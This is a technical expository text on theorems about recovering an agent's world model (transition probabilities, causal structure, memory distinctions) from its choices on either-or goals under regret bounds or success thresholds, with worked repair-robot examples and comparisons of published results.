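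An observer can use fewer queries by starting at k = 50, moving to 25 if the robot chooses "at most" or to 75 if it chooses "more than", and continuing to halve the remaining range. Seven queries are enough to locate a switch among 101 possible positions, which reduces the total to about 14,000. This works even if the robot's choices switch back and forth for k between 28 and 32, because the two inequalities require only some k at which it chooses "at most" after choosing "more than" at k − 1.

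Harwood and colleagues object that the goals feel unnatural because the robot has to start with a particular action, repeat one transition many times, and keep a tally. Richens and colleagues write their goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, "at most 30 of 100" becomes a list of every order in which the breakages could occur. Together, the two branches list all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

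Richens and colleagues defend this choice by noting that temporal logic is widely used to instruct robots, and that several recent agents can attempt arbitrary goals in the language without further training. They also expect other sets of tasks to support the same conclusion. If an agent does well enough on the probe's goals, its policy contains enough information, in principle, to work out a good policy for any other goal in that environment. Doing well on a fairly small set of dull tasks can therefore require as much knowledge as doing well on a very large, varied set.

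The probe also depends on the observer knowing what the agent is trying to do. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from an environment and a policy. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, inferring the environment from goals and a policy. According to *Math for AI safety*, if an observer knows neither the goal nor the environment, many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour, and no amount of observation can distinguish them without further assumptions.

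Researchers often look for world models inside a neural network by training a second, simpler model to read features, such as the positions on a game board, from the network's activations. Richens and colleagues compare this approach with their own procedure, which needs no access to the activations and so would work on a system whose developers keep its internals private. The second model typically recovers a representation of the environment's current state, whereas their procedure recovers the probabilities that govern how the state changes. Their procedure can miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly with it, because the agent would then violate the regret bound and the theorem would no longer guarantee that its choices reveal the model.

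### Why one-step goals are not enough

A one-step goal requires the environment to be in one of a given set of states immediately after the agent's first action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent could be optimal on every one-step goal and still reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. For any transition and any value between 0 and 1, the same policy is optimal in some environment where that transition has that probability.

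The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every policy is then optimal for every one-step goal, whatever probabilities the actions share, so observing an agent's policy can never rule out such an environment.

The conclusion does not depend on exact ties, which are rare. Suppose that repairing a broken machine leads to a working one with probability 0.6, and calling does so with probability 0.9. On a second machine, both actions work with probability 0.2 on 99% of occasions and behave as on the first machine on the remaining 1%. Repairing then works with probability 0.204 and calling with probability 0.207. Calling is still the better way to get a working machine and repairing the better way to keep it broken, so an optimal one-step robot would behave identically with either machine, although calling's chance of success has fallen from 0.9 to 0.207. With more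 states, the same blend preserves the ranking of the actions for every set of target states, because it scales each action's chance of reaching the set by the same factor and then adds the same amount.

A one-step goal only makes the agent compare two actions, and their order can stay the same even if both become much less reliable. The probe makes the agent compare two outcomes of one action, whose probabilities must add up to 1, and this fixes the scale. It needs more than one step because the agent has to signal its choice with its first action, before the trials begin. Even from a single trial, which makes a goal of depth 3, the observer can learn whether p is above or below one half, and each extra trial divides the range more finely.

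### Why one reward is not enough

An agent that pursues a single long-term aim reveals some information about its environment, but far less than a world model. Harwood and colleagues showed that a policy that is optimal for one reward function carries n log m bits about the environment, where n is now the number of states rather than the number of trials, as it was in the probe, and m is the number of actions. By comparison, the environment has nm(n − 1) unknown transition probabilities, because each of the nm combinations of state and action has n possible next states, whose probabilities add up to 1, so n − 1 of them are free.

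| Environment | Bits in an optimal policy | Unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Repair machine: 2 states, 2 actions | 2 | 4 |
| 20 states, 5 actions | about 46 | 1,900 |

If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, it takes about 3.3 bits to narrow one of the machine's four probabilities to a range a tenth wide. Narrowing all four takes about 13 bits, and the policy supplies 2. The shortfall grows with the environment, because the number of bits the policy supplies rises in proportion to the number of states, while the number of unknown probabilities rises roughly with the square of the number of states.

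The count is exact because each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and almost every environment has only one optimal policy. To prove the second fact, Harwood and colleagues treat the difference in value between two policies as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They therefore need just one environment in which the two policies perform differently. They take a state where the policies choose different actions, let the first policy's action lead straight to the most rewarding state, and let every other action, there and elsewhere, lead to a random state. The first policy then does better.

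The same result holds whether the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, a total over a fixed number of steps, or a long-run average. It also holds for a single step if the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the one-step theorem because the bits only record which action is best in each state. The blended machine above, for example, gives the same two bits as the original.

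Harwood and colleagues also show that an observer learns at most n log m bits, on average, by finding out which deterministic policy based only on the current state is optimal. This limit holds whatever the observer believed beforehand, because there are only mⁿ such policies. To learn more, the observer has to see what the agent does under other goals. Each query in the probe has two possible answers and so gives at most one bit. Locating a switch among 101 positions takes 6.7 bits, which is why the probe uses seven queries.

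Harwood and colleagues' result requires the agent to be exactly optimal, but only for one goal. They leave open how much information remains if the policy is only within δ of the best. Richens and colleagues' result allows any δ below 1 but requires low regret on a large family of goals. Harwood and colleagues' argument doesn't extend to those goals, because it requires that a policy affect its score only through the states it leads to, and the probe also specifies which actions the agent must take.

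### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes, so that reaching a particular state took some navigation. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps collected by acting at random.

They used a simpler probe than the one in the proof. Each goal offers the agent a choice between two unbroken runs, such as 33 breakages in 33 trials or no breakages in 100 trials. The observer holds one run fixed, lengthens the other until the agent's choice changes, and solves for the breakage probability that would make the two runs equally likely. With a breakage probability of 0.3, an optimal agent prefers 29 breakages in a row to 100 trials without one, but not 30, which gives an estimate of about 0.299.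 These goals are much shorter to write down, but the guarantee on the error is weaker.

The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

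Deeper goals help up to a depth of about 50 and very little after that, because the probe then recovers the agent's estimates almost perfectly and the remaining error is in the estimates themselves. An agent trained for 500 steps has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times, and deeper goals cannot correct the resulting errors in its estimates. An agent trained for 10,000 steps has tried each about 100 times, which should reduce sampling error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The error in the bottom row falls by a factor of 5.

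More experience also let the agents keep their average regret low on deeper goals. As the goal depth n they could handle at a given average regret increased, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem.

However, none of this followed from the theorem, because the agents violated its premise. For every amount of training and every depth, Richens and colleagues found goals on which the regret was 1, and at δ = 1 the theorem guarantees nothing. Extreme regret is easy to incur on the simpler probe. For example, the robot that estimates the breakage rate at 0.32 when it is really 0.3 chooses 33 breakages in a row over 100 trials without one. The run without breakages is about 58 times as likely, so the robot's regret is 98%, compared with at most 42% on the cumulative goals with the same number of trials. Both runs have a probability below one in a quadrillion, so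 its additive regret is practically zero.

Recovery succeeded because the agents' switch points were close to correct on average, even though the agents had very high regret on a few goals near the switch. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that fits this case better because it requires only low average regret over the goals the probe uses.

Richens and colleagues built these agents with world models. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and answered a query by calculating which branch was better according to its estimates. The recovery procedure used only these answers, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the answers of an agent that has one, at least in a small environment and when the agent reasons correctly from its estimates. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would come to encode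 one. The evidence that it would comes from the proof.

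## Does the regret result survive randomness, hidden states and changing environments?

Richens and colleagues proved their recovery theorem for an agent that never randomises, sees the full state, and acts in an environment whose transition probabilities stay fixed. Many real agents meet none of these conditions. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning often output a probability for each action, sensors miss parts of the state, and transition probabilities change as machines wear out. Other theorems drop these conditions, but they usually give a less accurate estimate or need a stronger premise elsewhere.

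### Agents that randomise

A deterministic agent that prefers the worse of two branches takes it every time, but an agent that randomises may take it only occasionally, so the observer needs to know how often a given regret bound allows the worse choice.

The answer comes from the identity of Nayebi that gave the muddled repair robot its regret of one ninth. Let the two success probabilities be b and s, with b > s, and let w be the probability that the agent takes the worse branch. Then

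V = (1 − w)b + ws = b − w(b − s).

No mixture of the two branches can beat the better one, so V* = b. Dividing the shortfall by V* gives

regret = w(b − s)/b.

For example, if the branches succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that takes the better one 90% of the time has a regret of 0.1 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.075.

The observer uses this equation to work out a limit on w from the agent's regret. If an agent's regret on these branches is at most 7.5%, it takes the worse one at most 10% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, an agent with the same regret bound could take the worse branch up to 97.5% of the time. An agent can also lose by making mistakes in the trials after a good first choice, but this only adds to its regret, so the limit on w still holds.

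Cifuentes proves a recovery theorem for random agents from an equivalent inequality. The observer offers the same either-or goals as before, in which the agent bets that a transition will occur at most k times in n trials or more than k times. For each k, the observer notes how often the agent picks each branch. The estimate of p is x/n, where x is the largest k at which the agent picks "more than k" at least as often as "at most k". If the agent's regret is at most δ on every goal, and δ is below 1/2, the estimate is off by at most

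√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n,

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ).

The limit of 1/2 on δ comes from an agent that tosses a fair coin on every goal. It takes the worse branch half the time, so its regret is (b − s)/2b, where b and s are the better and worse branches' chances of success. That regret is never more than 1/2, so the agent meets the bound δ = 1/2 on every goal even though its choices don't depend on p. A deterministic agent can't meet the bound while ignoring p, because its regret is close to 1 when it takes a branch much less likely to succeed than the other. This is why Richens and colleagues could allow any δ below 1. Cifuentes attributes the limit of 1/2 to the two-branch goals in his proof.

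When δ is below 1/2, the agent must favour the better branch whenever that branch's best success probability exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.56. In the repair example, with p = 0.3 and 100 trials, only the bets at k = 29 and k = 30 fall below it, so the observer's estimate must lie between 0.28 and 0.30. For δ = 0.4 the threshold rises to 0.83, and the range of possible estimates widens.

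Cifuentes concludes that an agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, although it can do so less precisely. He compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a fast randomised test uses well-known facts about arithmetic and the efficient deterministic test relies on deeper theory.

### Low regret on average

Cifuentes still requires low regret on every goal, while Nayebi requires only that regret average at most δ̄ over the probe's goals, with every transition and every value of k weighted equally. For each transition, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k, subtracts one half and divides by n. A perfect robot in the repair example chooses "more than k" for k from 0 to 29, so the sum is 30 and the estimate is (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295.

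To bound the error, Nayebi divides the bets into close and clear ones. A bet is clear if the better branch succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + γ, where the observer can set γ anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The average error over all transitions is then at most

2t × (average of √(p(1 − p)/n)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

- The term containing t allows for close bets. Regret hardly constrains the agent there, so the proof assumes that it gets them all wrong. The number of close bets grows only as √n, so their share of all the bets shrinks as n rises.
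- The term δ̄/c allows for mistakes on clear bets. Each such mistake costs a regret of at least c, so an average regret of δ̄ limits their share to δ̄/c.
- The term of order 1/n covers rounding, because the agent's switch point is a whole number and may differ slightly from np.

Deeper goals don't reduce δ̄/c. If a robot believes the machine breaks 20% of the time when the true rate is 30%, then over 10,000 trials it gets every bet from k = 2,000 to k = 2,999 wrong and all the others right. Its regret is close to 100% on almost all of those bets, but they make up only a tenth of the total, so its average regret is just under 10%. The observer's estimate will be 0.2 however many trials the goals contain. On these goals, average regret therefore roughly measures the error in the agent's own estimates.

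The table compares the guaranteed error for a transition with p = 0.3 and a regret of 10%. The last row uses the best choice of γ and assumes that every other transition is equally uncertain.

| Theorem | Can the agent randomise? | Regret of at most 10% | Error bound, 100 trials | Error bound, 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | no | on every goal | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Cifuentes | yes | on every goal | 0.074 | 0.006 |
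| Nayebi | yes | on average | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Allowing randomness weakens the result only slightly, but bounding average regret instead of regret on every goal weakens it a great deal. However, a tester can estimate average regret from a sample of goals, but can't use a sample to rule out that the agent fails on some goal.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable environment, the agent's observations depend on the state but may not identify it, which makes randomness more useful. Cifuentes describes a world with three states, two of which look identical, where the agent must take both of its actions to reach the third. A deterministic rule based only on the current observation takes the same action in both identical-looking states and never reaches the third, while an agent that moves at random reaches it with probability 1. The original proof used a deterministic rule of this kind to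 complete the trials, so it doesn't apply directly to partially observable environments.

Cifuentes fixes the proof by letting the agent act at random. Suppose the repair robot's sensor fails, so it can't tell whether the machine is working. The observer asks it to bet on how many breakages will occur in 100 trials, where a trial is still a call to an engineer while the machine is working. After its opening action, the blind robot can call and repair at random. It will eventually have called 100 times while the machine was working, though it won't know which calls those were, and the number of breakages has the same binomial distribution as before. Each branch is as achievable for the blind robot as for one that can see, so the recovery theorem for random agents holds with the same error bound.

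Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive, because it applies even if every state looks the same. An agent that could never tell where it was would still have to know the transition probabilities. He attributes this to the goals, which don't test navigation. After the first action, moving at random is optimal, so the agent only has to work out which branch is likelier, which depends only on p. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Random movement is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

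The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent came to know p. A blind robot could not have learned the value 0.3 by watching the machine. It would need feedback on whether it had achieved its past goals, or a designer who built the number in. Fewer agents are likely to satisfy the theorem's premise when more of the environment is hidden.

Recovery can fail if goals refer only to observations, such as "make the light turn green twice". If every state produces the same observation, the transition probabilities don't affect whether a policy achieves such a goal, so an observer learns nothing about them from which policies are optimal. In most environments, observations reveal some but not all of the state, and Cifuentes does not determine which transitions an observer could recover in those cases.

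### What memory has to keep apart

For goals about observations, Nayebi asks what the agent must remember. Each of his tests consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observations that count as a "yes". The agent bets yes or no, and the actions then run regardless of its bet, so only its prediction matters.

Suppose a red light means that a machine has either a blown fuse or a worn bearing, and that fuses tend to blow in storms. A robot must bet on whether replacing the fuse will turn the light green, which has probability 0.8 after a stormy night and 0.2 after a calm one. If the robot remembers only the current light, it must bet yes with the same probability q in both cases. By the identity for random agents, its regret is 0.75(1 − q) after a storm and 0.75q after a calm night, which averages 0.375 for any q. A robot with lower average regret on these two histories must have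 a memory that differs between them.

The general theorem concerns a randomly drawn test and pair of histories that end in the same observation. Let f be the probability that the agent's memory is identical for the two histories and that the test separates them, meaning the test has a probability of at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. The average regret is then at least f × c/2, with c defined as before. For γ = 0.3 and an average regret of 5%, f can be at most 13%. The result holds for any form of memory, from a written log to the activations of a neural network.

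An agent needs to remember only the distinctions that reverse its best bet. If the probabilities were 0.9 after a storm and 0.6 after a calm night, the best bet would be yes either way, so an optimal robot could forget the storm. For the same reason, bets of this kind can't show how large a probability is. Nayebi's example is a world that shows one observation forever with probability r and another forever otherwise. The best bet on every test is the same for any r above 1/2, so even a perfect agent's bets would not let an observer distinguish 0.6 from 0.95.

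Bets against a lottery solve this problem. The observer lets the agent choose between betting on a test and taking a ticket that wins with a known probability. If the agent takes a ticket that wins with probability 0.85 but bets on the test when the ticket's probability is 0.75, it puts the test's probability between the two. With K evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error of the resulting estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten tickets, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%. The observer has to repeat this for every history and test. Nayebi also gives conditions under which the observer can recover from the bets a general rule for updating the predictions after each action and observation. The main condition is that a fixed linear formula turns the agent's current predictions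 on a finite set of tests into its later ones.

Nayebi also concludes that if the environment switches between regimes that reverse the best bet on the same test, the agent's memory must track the regime. He compares this to the way emotional states influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that such an agent feels anything. He proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither stores more distinctions than the tests require, their memory states are the same up to relabelling. For tests that fall into separate blocks, his "informational modularity" result shows only that memory keeps the distinctions needed for each block. A single undivided memory that recorded everything would also satisfy it.

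Nayebi's agents make predictions, while the actions are fixed in advance. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a counterpart for agents that choose their own actions in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Their agent sees the full state but starts without knowing which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments call for different actions in the same state, and every good policy is likely to pass through that state. An agent that is nearly optimal in both must then arrive there with different memories in each.

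The theorem assumes an additive regret bound on the agent's total reward, with later rewards counting for less. For example, suppose every good policy reaches the critical state after ten steps, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, and a wrong action in that state loses 0.5 in reward. The theorem then applies if the agent's regret is below 0.226 in both environments. If its regret is 0.05 in each, the distributions of its memory on arrival can overlap by at most about 22%.

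Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer could decode approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but they assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate the value of each action on a set of one-step goals. A regret bound alone doesn't guarantee this.

An experiment in a small maze tested both ideas. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent knows whether its goal is at the upper or lower end, but in one of two environments the up and down controls are reversed. A neural network without memory succeeded 19% of the time, although always pressing the same button at the fork would have succeeded 50% of the time. Networks with some form of memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time.

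The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the environment from each network's activations at the fork. On the first arrival its accuracy was 48%, no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor shows which way the controls work. Once an agent had tried one arm and come back, the accuracy was at least 97% for the networks with memory and 50% for the one without. Read strictly, the theorem concerns the first arrival, since an agent that knew the controls would have no reason to return. No agent can distinguish the environments at that point, so none can satisfy the theorem's premise in this maze. The results on later visits therefore illustrate the theorem but do not test it.

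### Environments that change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that must still do well when its environment changes, and that knows how it has changed. The agent sees some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. The paper describes the environment with a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

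The regret bound here is additive. After every change in a large set, the agent's expected utility must be within δ of the best possible for the changed environment. The set contains local interventions and every random mixture of them. A local intervention alters one variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a constant, or swapping yes and no. Richens and Everitt use only these changes because more complicated ones would presuppose the causal structure they want to recover.

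A simple case, with numbers from an example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), shows how the recovery works. A robot predicts whether a machine will overheat and earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. An observer wants to know how likely a dusty machine is to overheat. The true probability is 0.7.

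1. The observer tells the robot that someone will make the machine dusty. The robot predicts overheating.
2. The observer changes the scenario. With probability q someone will make the machine dusty, and otherwise someone will force it to stay cool. The probability of overheating is now 0.7q.
3. The observer varies q. The robot's prediction changes where 0.7q = 0.5, at q = 5/7.
4. The observer, who sees only this switch point, divides 0.5 by 5/7 and gets 0.7.

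The observer then repeats the procedure for a clean machine and finds a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, dust must influence overheating. If instead overheating stirred up dust, making the machine dusty would not change its chance of overheating. The observer uses the mixing probability q in the same way as the number k in the probe for transition probabilities, adjusting a known quantity until the agent changes its choice.

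If the robot has a regret of up to 0.1 and doesn't randomise, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, and the observer's estimate can lie anywhere between 0.64 and 0.78. The observer could miss a causal link that changed the probability only from 0.70 to 0.72.

Richens and Everitt apply this reasoning to each cause of the utility, then to the causes of those causes, and so on. They prove that in almost all environments, an observer can use an optimal agent's policies to recover the diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average. If the agent instead has a small regret bound δ, the observer gets an approximate model that may lack weak causal links, with errors that grow in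 proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can use it to find policies with low regret.

A single utility is enough here because the environment varies instead of the goal. In a fixed environment, an optimal policy for a single reward reveals only a few bits of information about the environment.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Data on how often a disease and a symptom occur together don't, in general, show which causes the other. A program that keeps its regret low after any change to either must have that information, and without further assumptions, no training method can extract it from such data alone.

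### How strong is the premise?

The agent must do well after every mixture of local interventions, however far-fetched, on every variable that influences its utility. Critics on research forums have also pointed out that the agent receives a description of each intervention directly. A real agent has to detect changes with sensors that are part of the world and may be affected by those changes.

Richens and Everitt anticipate the second point, noting that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, because an agent can ignore the description of the change if it doesn't need it. Any knowledge required for the easier task is therefore also required for the harder one. This defends the inference from competence to a causal model, but it doesn't make such competence any more common. They acknowledge that the breadth of the premise is a limitation and expect that agents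 robust to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

Another criticism is that Richens and Everitt treat hiding some of the agent's inputs as a local intervention. Fixing a variable at a constant value hides it from the agent, but also changes everything else that depends on it. Hiding it from the agent alone changes the structure of the diagram, which local interventions are not supposed to do.

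The theorem does not cover the repair robot, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision has no effect on the variables its utility depends on. That is true of a weather forecaster, but the robot changes the state of a machine. A task is *mediated* when the decision affects utility through the environment. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such tasks, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that it does. They also identify conditions under which an observer can learn enough from one robust agent to work out optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

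*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents*, their earlier workshop paper, requires the observer to know in advance all the variables, the utility function, and how the decision influences the variables it directly affects. In one of its examples, a program switches on a sprinkler to keep the grass wet, with a penalty for wasting water. Here the observer must know the probability that the grass is wet given the sprinkler and the rain. The algorithm then recovers the rest of the model, such as how the month affects the chance of rain. It also requires an agent that is exactly optimal after every intervention, so a regret bound isn't enough.

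These requirements matter for the repair robot. If the only variables are the machine's current and next states, the robot's decision directly affects the next state. The observer would then have to know the probabilities of moving from one state to another before starting, and the probe of Richens and colleagues recovers these probabilities. The two methods are therefore complementary, because varying the goals reveals what the agent's actions do and varying the environment reveals how its other variables influence one another.

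### Causal facts that stay out of reach

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels of difficulty: which things occur together, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently on a particular occasion. Transition probabilities answer questions about interventions if taking an action counts as intervening. Nayebi shows that if they match the effects of intervening only approximately, the mismatch adds to the recovery error.

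Even exact transition probabilities may not show how variables influence each other at a single moment. Suppose that at every step a machine is equally likely to be hot with its alarm on or cool with its alarm off. The heat might set off the alarm, or a fault in the alarm circuit might heat the machine. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from an agent's success on goals in a fixed environment. We can with Richens and Everitt's agent, because it must also do well when someone silences the alarm.

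When outcomes are random, neither a regret bound nor a success threshold can settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi's proof uses two models that can be pictured as two machines on which repairing and calling an engineer each work half the time. On any given day, either both or neither would work on the first machine, while exactly one would work on the second. If the robot repairs the machine successfully, calling would also have worked on the first machine but not on the second. The two machines have identical transition probabilities, so every policy has the same success probability on both for every goal, and neither criterion can distinguish them. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise the observer needs to know how chance enters the mechanism, for example whether the same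 loose wire would make both the robot and the engineer fail.

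## What can be inferred from an agent that only passes a success threshold?

A tester who does not know the best possible success rate can still report that the agent reached each goal on a list at least, say, a third of the time. If the agent never randomises, an observer can then infer from each either-or goal a minimum success probability for the branch the agent chose. This minimum is as informative as a regret bound for some goals and uninformative for others.

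### Low thresholds and a robot that never randomises

For each k from 0 to 100, the probe for transition probabilities has the robot bet on the number of breakages in 100 trials. It either calls first to bet on at most k or repairs first to bet on more than k. Richens and colleagues analyse this probe under a regret bound, not a success threshold, so the derivation below is new, but it uses only their inequalities.

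Let X be the number of breakages, and let k* be the smallest k at which the robot calls first. Suppose the robot is deterministic and wins each of the 101 bets with probability at least θ.

1. At k*, the robot bets on "at most k*" and wins with probability at least θ, so P(X ≤ k*) ≥ θ.
2. At k* − 1, it bets on "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "at least k*", so P(X ≥ k*) ≥ θ.

Under a regret bound, the same two probabilities had to be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Setting this expression equal to θ and solving for δ gives

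δ = (1 − 2θ)/(1 − θ).

A threshold of 1/3 therefore limits the robot's choices exactly as a regret bound of 1/2 does. Under either, if the machine breaks 30% of the time, the robot must switch somewhere between k = 28 and k = 32. A threshold of θ = 1/2 is equivalent to a regret bound of zero. A deterministic robot with at least a 1/2 chance of winning each bet must always choose the more likely side, so the observer can find the median of X exactly.

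For goals in general, a threshold of 1/3 guarantees only that regret is at most 2/3. The bound is tighter for a bet because the probabilities of its two sides add up to 1. If the robot backs a side that wins a third of the time, the other side wins two thirds of the time, and the robot's regret is (2/3 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. A minimum probability for the side the robot backed also sets a maximum for the side it rejected, so an observer can use the threshold to compare the two sides.

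The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then gives an error bound, by the same steps as before:

|k*/n − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p)(1 − θ) / (nθ) ).

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any θ above zero. Even if the robot guarantees only a 1% chance of winning each bet, it must switch its call somewhere between k = 20 and k = 41. A robot that ignored k and always called first would fail this test, because at k = 0 its chance of winning would be about 3 in 10¹⁶.

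The two criteria are equivalent here only in how they constrain the robot's first action. Suppose the robot backs a side that is certain to win but then performs the trials badly and succeeds only 40% of the time. It passes the threshold of 1/3, but its regret is 60%, which exceeds the bound of 1/2.

### Additive regret and occasional failures

An additive regret bound also converts into a success threshold on these bets. If the robot backs a side that wins with probability c < 1/2, the other side wins with probability 1 − c and the shortfall is 1 − 2c. This is at most ε exactly when c is at least (1 − ε)/2, so an additive bound of ε is equivalent to a threshold of θ = (1 − ε)/2. For example, a threshold of 1/3 corresponds to an additive bound of 1/3 and a ratio bound of 1/2.

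Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a recovery theorem from an additive bound. Their interest is in robots that handle objects on a table, and they recover transition probabilities only for the actions that such a robot can reliably carry out in a given state, which they call affordances. The main term in their error bound is

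½ √( (1 + ε) / (n(1 − ε)) ).

Substituting ε = 1 − 2θ turns this into the threshold formula above, with p(1 − p) replaced by its largest possible value, 1/4.

Their theorem also holds when the agent misses the bound on some goals. Let η be the maximum chance of a miss on a randomly drawn goal. The probability that the error exceeds the main term by more than g is then at most ρ^(ng)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)). For example, if ε = 1/3, n = 100 and η = 0.1, the main term is 0.07, and the chance of an error above 0.17 is at most about 1.5%. By the conversion, the same should hold for a robot that passes a threshold of 1/3 on nine bets out of ten.

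That guarantee assumes that failures on different goals are independent. The robot that puts the breakage rate at 20% instead of 30% violates this assumption, because it loses a whole block of neighbouring bets. If the theorem applied, the robot's error of 0.1 would be practically impossible with enough trials. Nayebi's theorem for low average regret does not assume independence, and it allows an error of this size.

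### Why a higher bar reveals less

A threshold above 1/2 cannot apply to every bet. With p = 0.3, even a perfect robot wins the bet at k = 29 only 54% of the time, and with more trials the chance of winning the closest bet falls towards 1/2. If a tester demands 80% on all 101 bets, every robot fails, so a theorem about the robots that pass would apply to none.

The conditional threshold avoids this because it covers only the bets that some robot could win with probability θ. With θ = 0.9, it covers the bets up to k = 23, where the strong side is "more than k", and the bets from k = 36 upwards, where the strong side is "at most k". On a covered bet the weak side wins at most 10% of the time, so a robot that must win 90% of the time has to back the strong side. It can back either side on the 12 bets in between, so its switch can come anywhere from k = 24 to k = 36.

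The same argument works for any θ above 1/2. If the robot calls first at k*, then "more than k*" must have a probability below θ, so P(X ≤ k*) is greater than 1 − θ. The same reasoning at k* − 1 shows that P(X ≥ k*) is also greater than 1 − θ. A conditional threshold of θ therefore gives an observer the same information as an ordinary threshold of 1 − θ.

The table lists the results for a deterministic robot with p = 0.3 and 100 trials.

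| Threshold θ | Bets it covers | Ratio regret bound with the same effect | Possible switch points | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | all 101 | 0.99 | 20 to 41 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | all 101 | 0.89 | 24 to 36 | 0.06 |
| 1/3 | all 101 | 0.50 | 28 to 32 | 0.02 |
| 1/2 | all 101 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 97 | 0.50 | 28 to 32 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 89 | 0.89 | 24 to 36 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.99 | 20 to 41 | 0.11 |

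We can infer much less about the machine from the choices of a robot that wins 99% of the time wherever that is possible than from those of a robot that wins every bet a third of the time, even though the first robot sounds more impressive. Only close bets can distinguish a breakage rate of 0.30 from one of 0.33, and a high success threshold excludes those bets from the test.

Longer goals compensate for a high threshold because the uncovered bets make up a smaller share of the total. With 10,000 trials and θ = 0.9, the observer's estimate is within about 0.006 of the truth. The premise is still somewhat circular, though, because p, the number the observer wants to find, determines which bets the conditional threshold covers. An observer who already trusts that the robot meets the threshold can use the result, but a tester would need to know p to confirm that the robot does.

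### The coin-flipping robot

Now suppose that the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its first action and then carries out the trials properly. Its chance of winning is

½ P(X ≤ k) + ½ P(X > k) = ½

for every k and every p. It passes any threshold up to 1/2 on all 101 bets, whether the machine breaks 1% of the time or 99%. The threshold of 1/2, which located the median exactly when the robot was deterministic, guarantees nothing once the robot can randomise. Any regret bound below 1/2 still excludes the coin-flipper.

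An observer might still learn something from a particular robot that passes a low threshold. If it calls first with probability q, where q is more than 1/2, then its winning chance is at most qF + (1 − q)(1 − F), where F is short for P(X ≤ k). Since this must be at least θ,

F ≥ (θ + q − 1)/(2q − 1).

For example, if θ = 0.4 and the robot calls first 90% of the time, F is at least 0.375. As q approaches 1/2, the lower bound drops below zero and no longer constrains F. How much the observer learns therefore depends on how decisive this robot is, whereas a selection theorem has to hold for every agent that passes.

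A conditional threshold above 1/2 does exclude guessing. Let b be the better side's chance of winning, and w the probability that the robot backs the worse side. The robot wins with probability at most b − w(2b − 1), by the identity that Nayebi uses for random agents. On a bet with b ≥ θ, this must be at least θ, so

w ≤ (b − θ)/(2b − 1).

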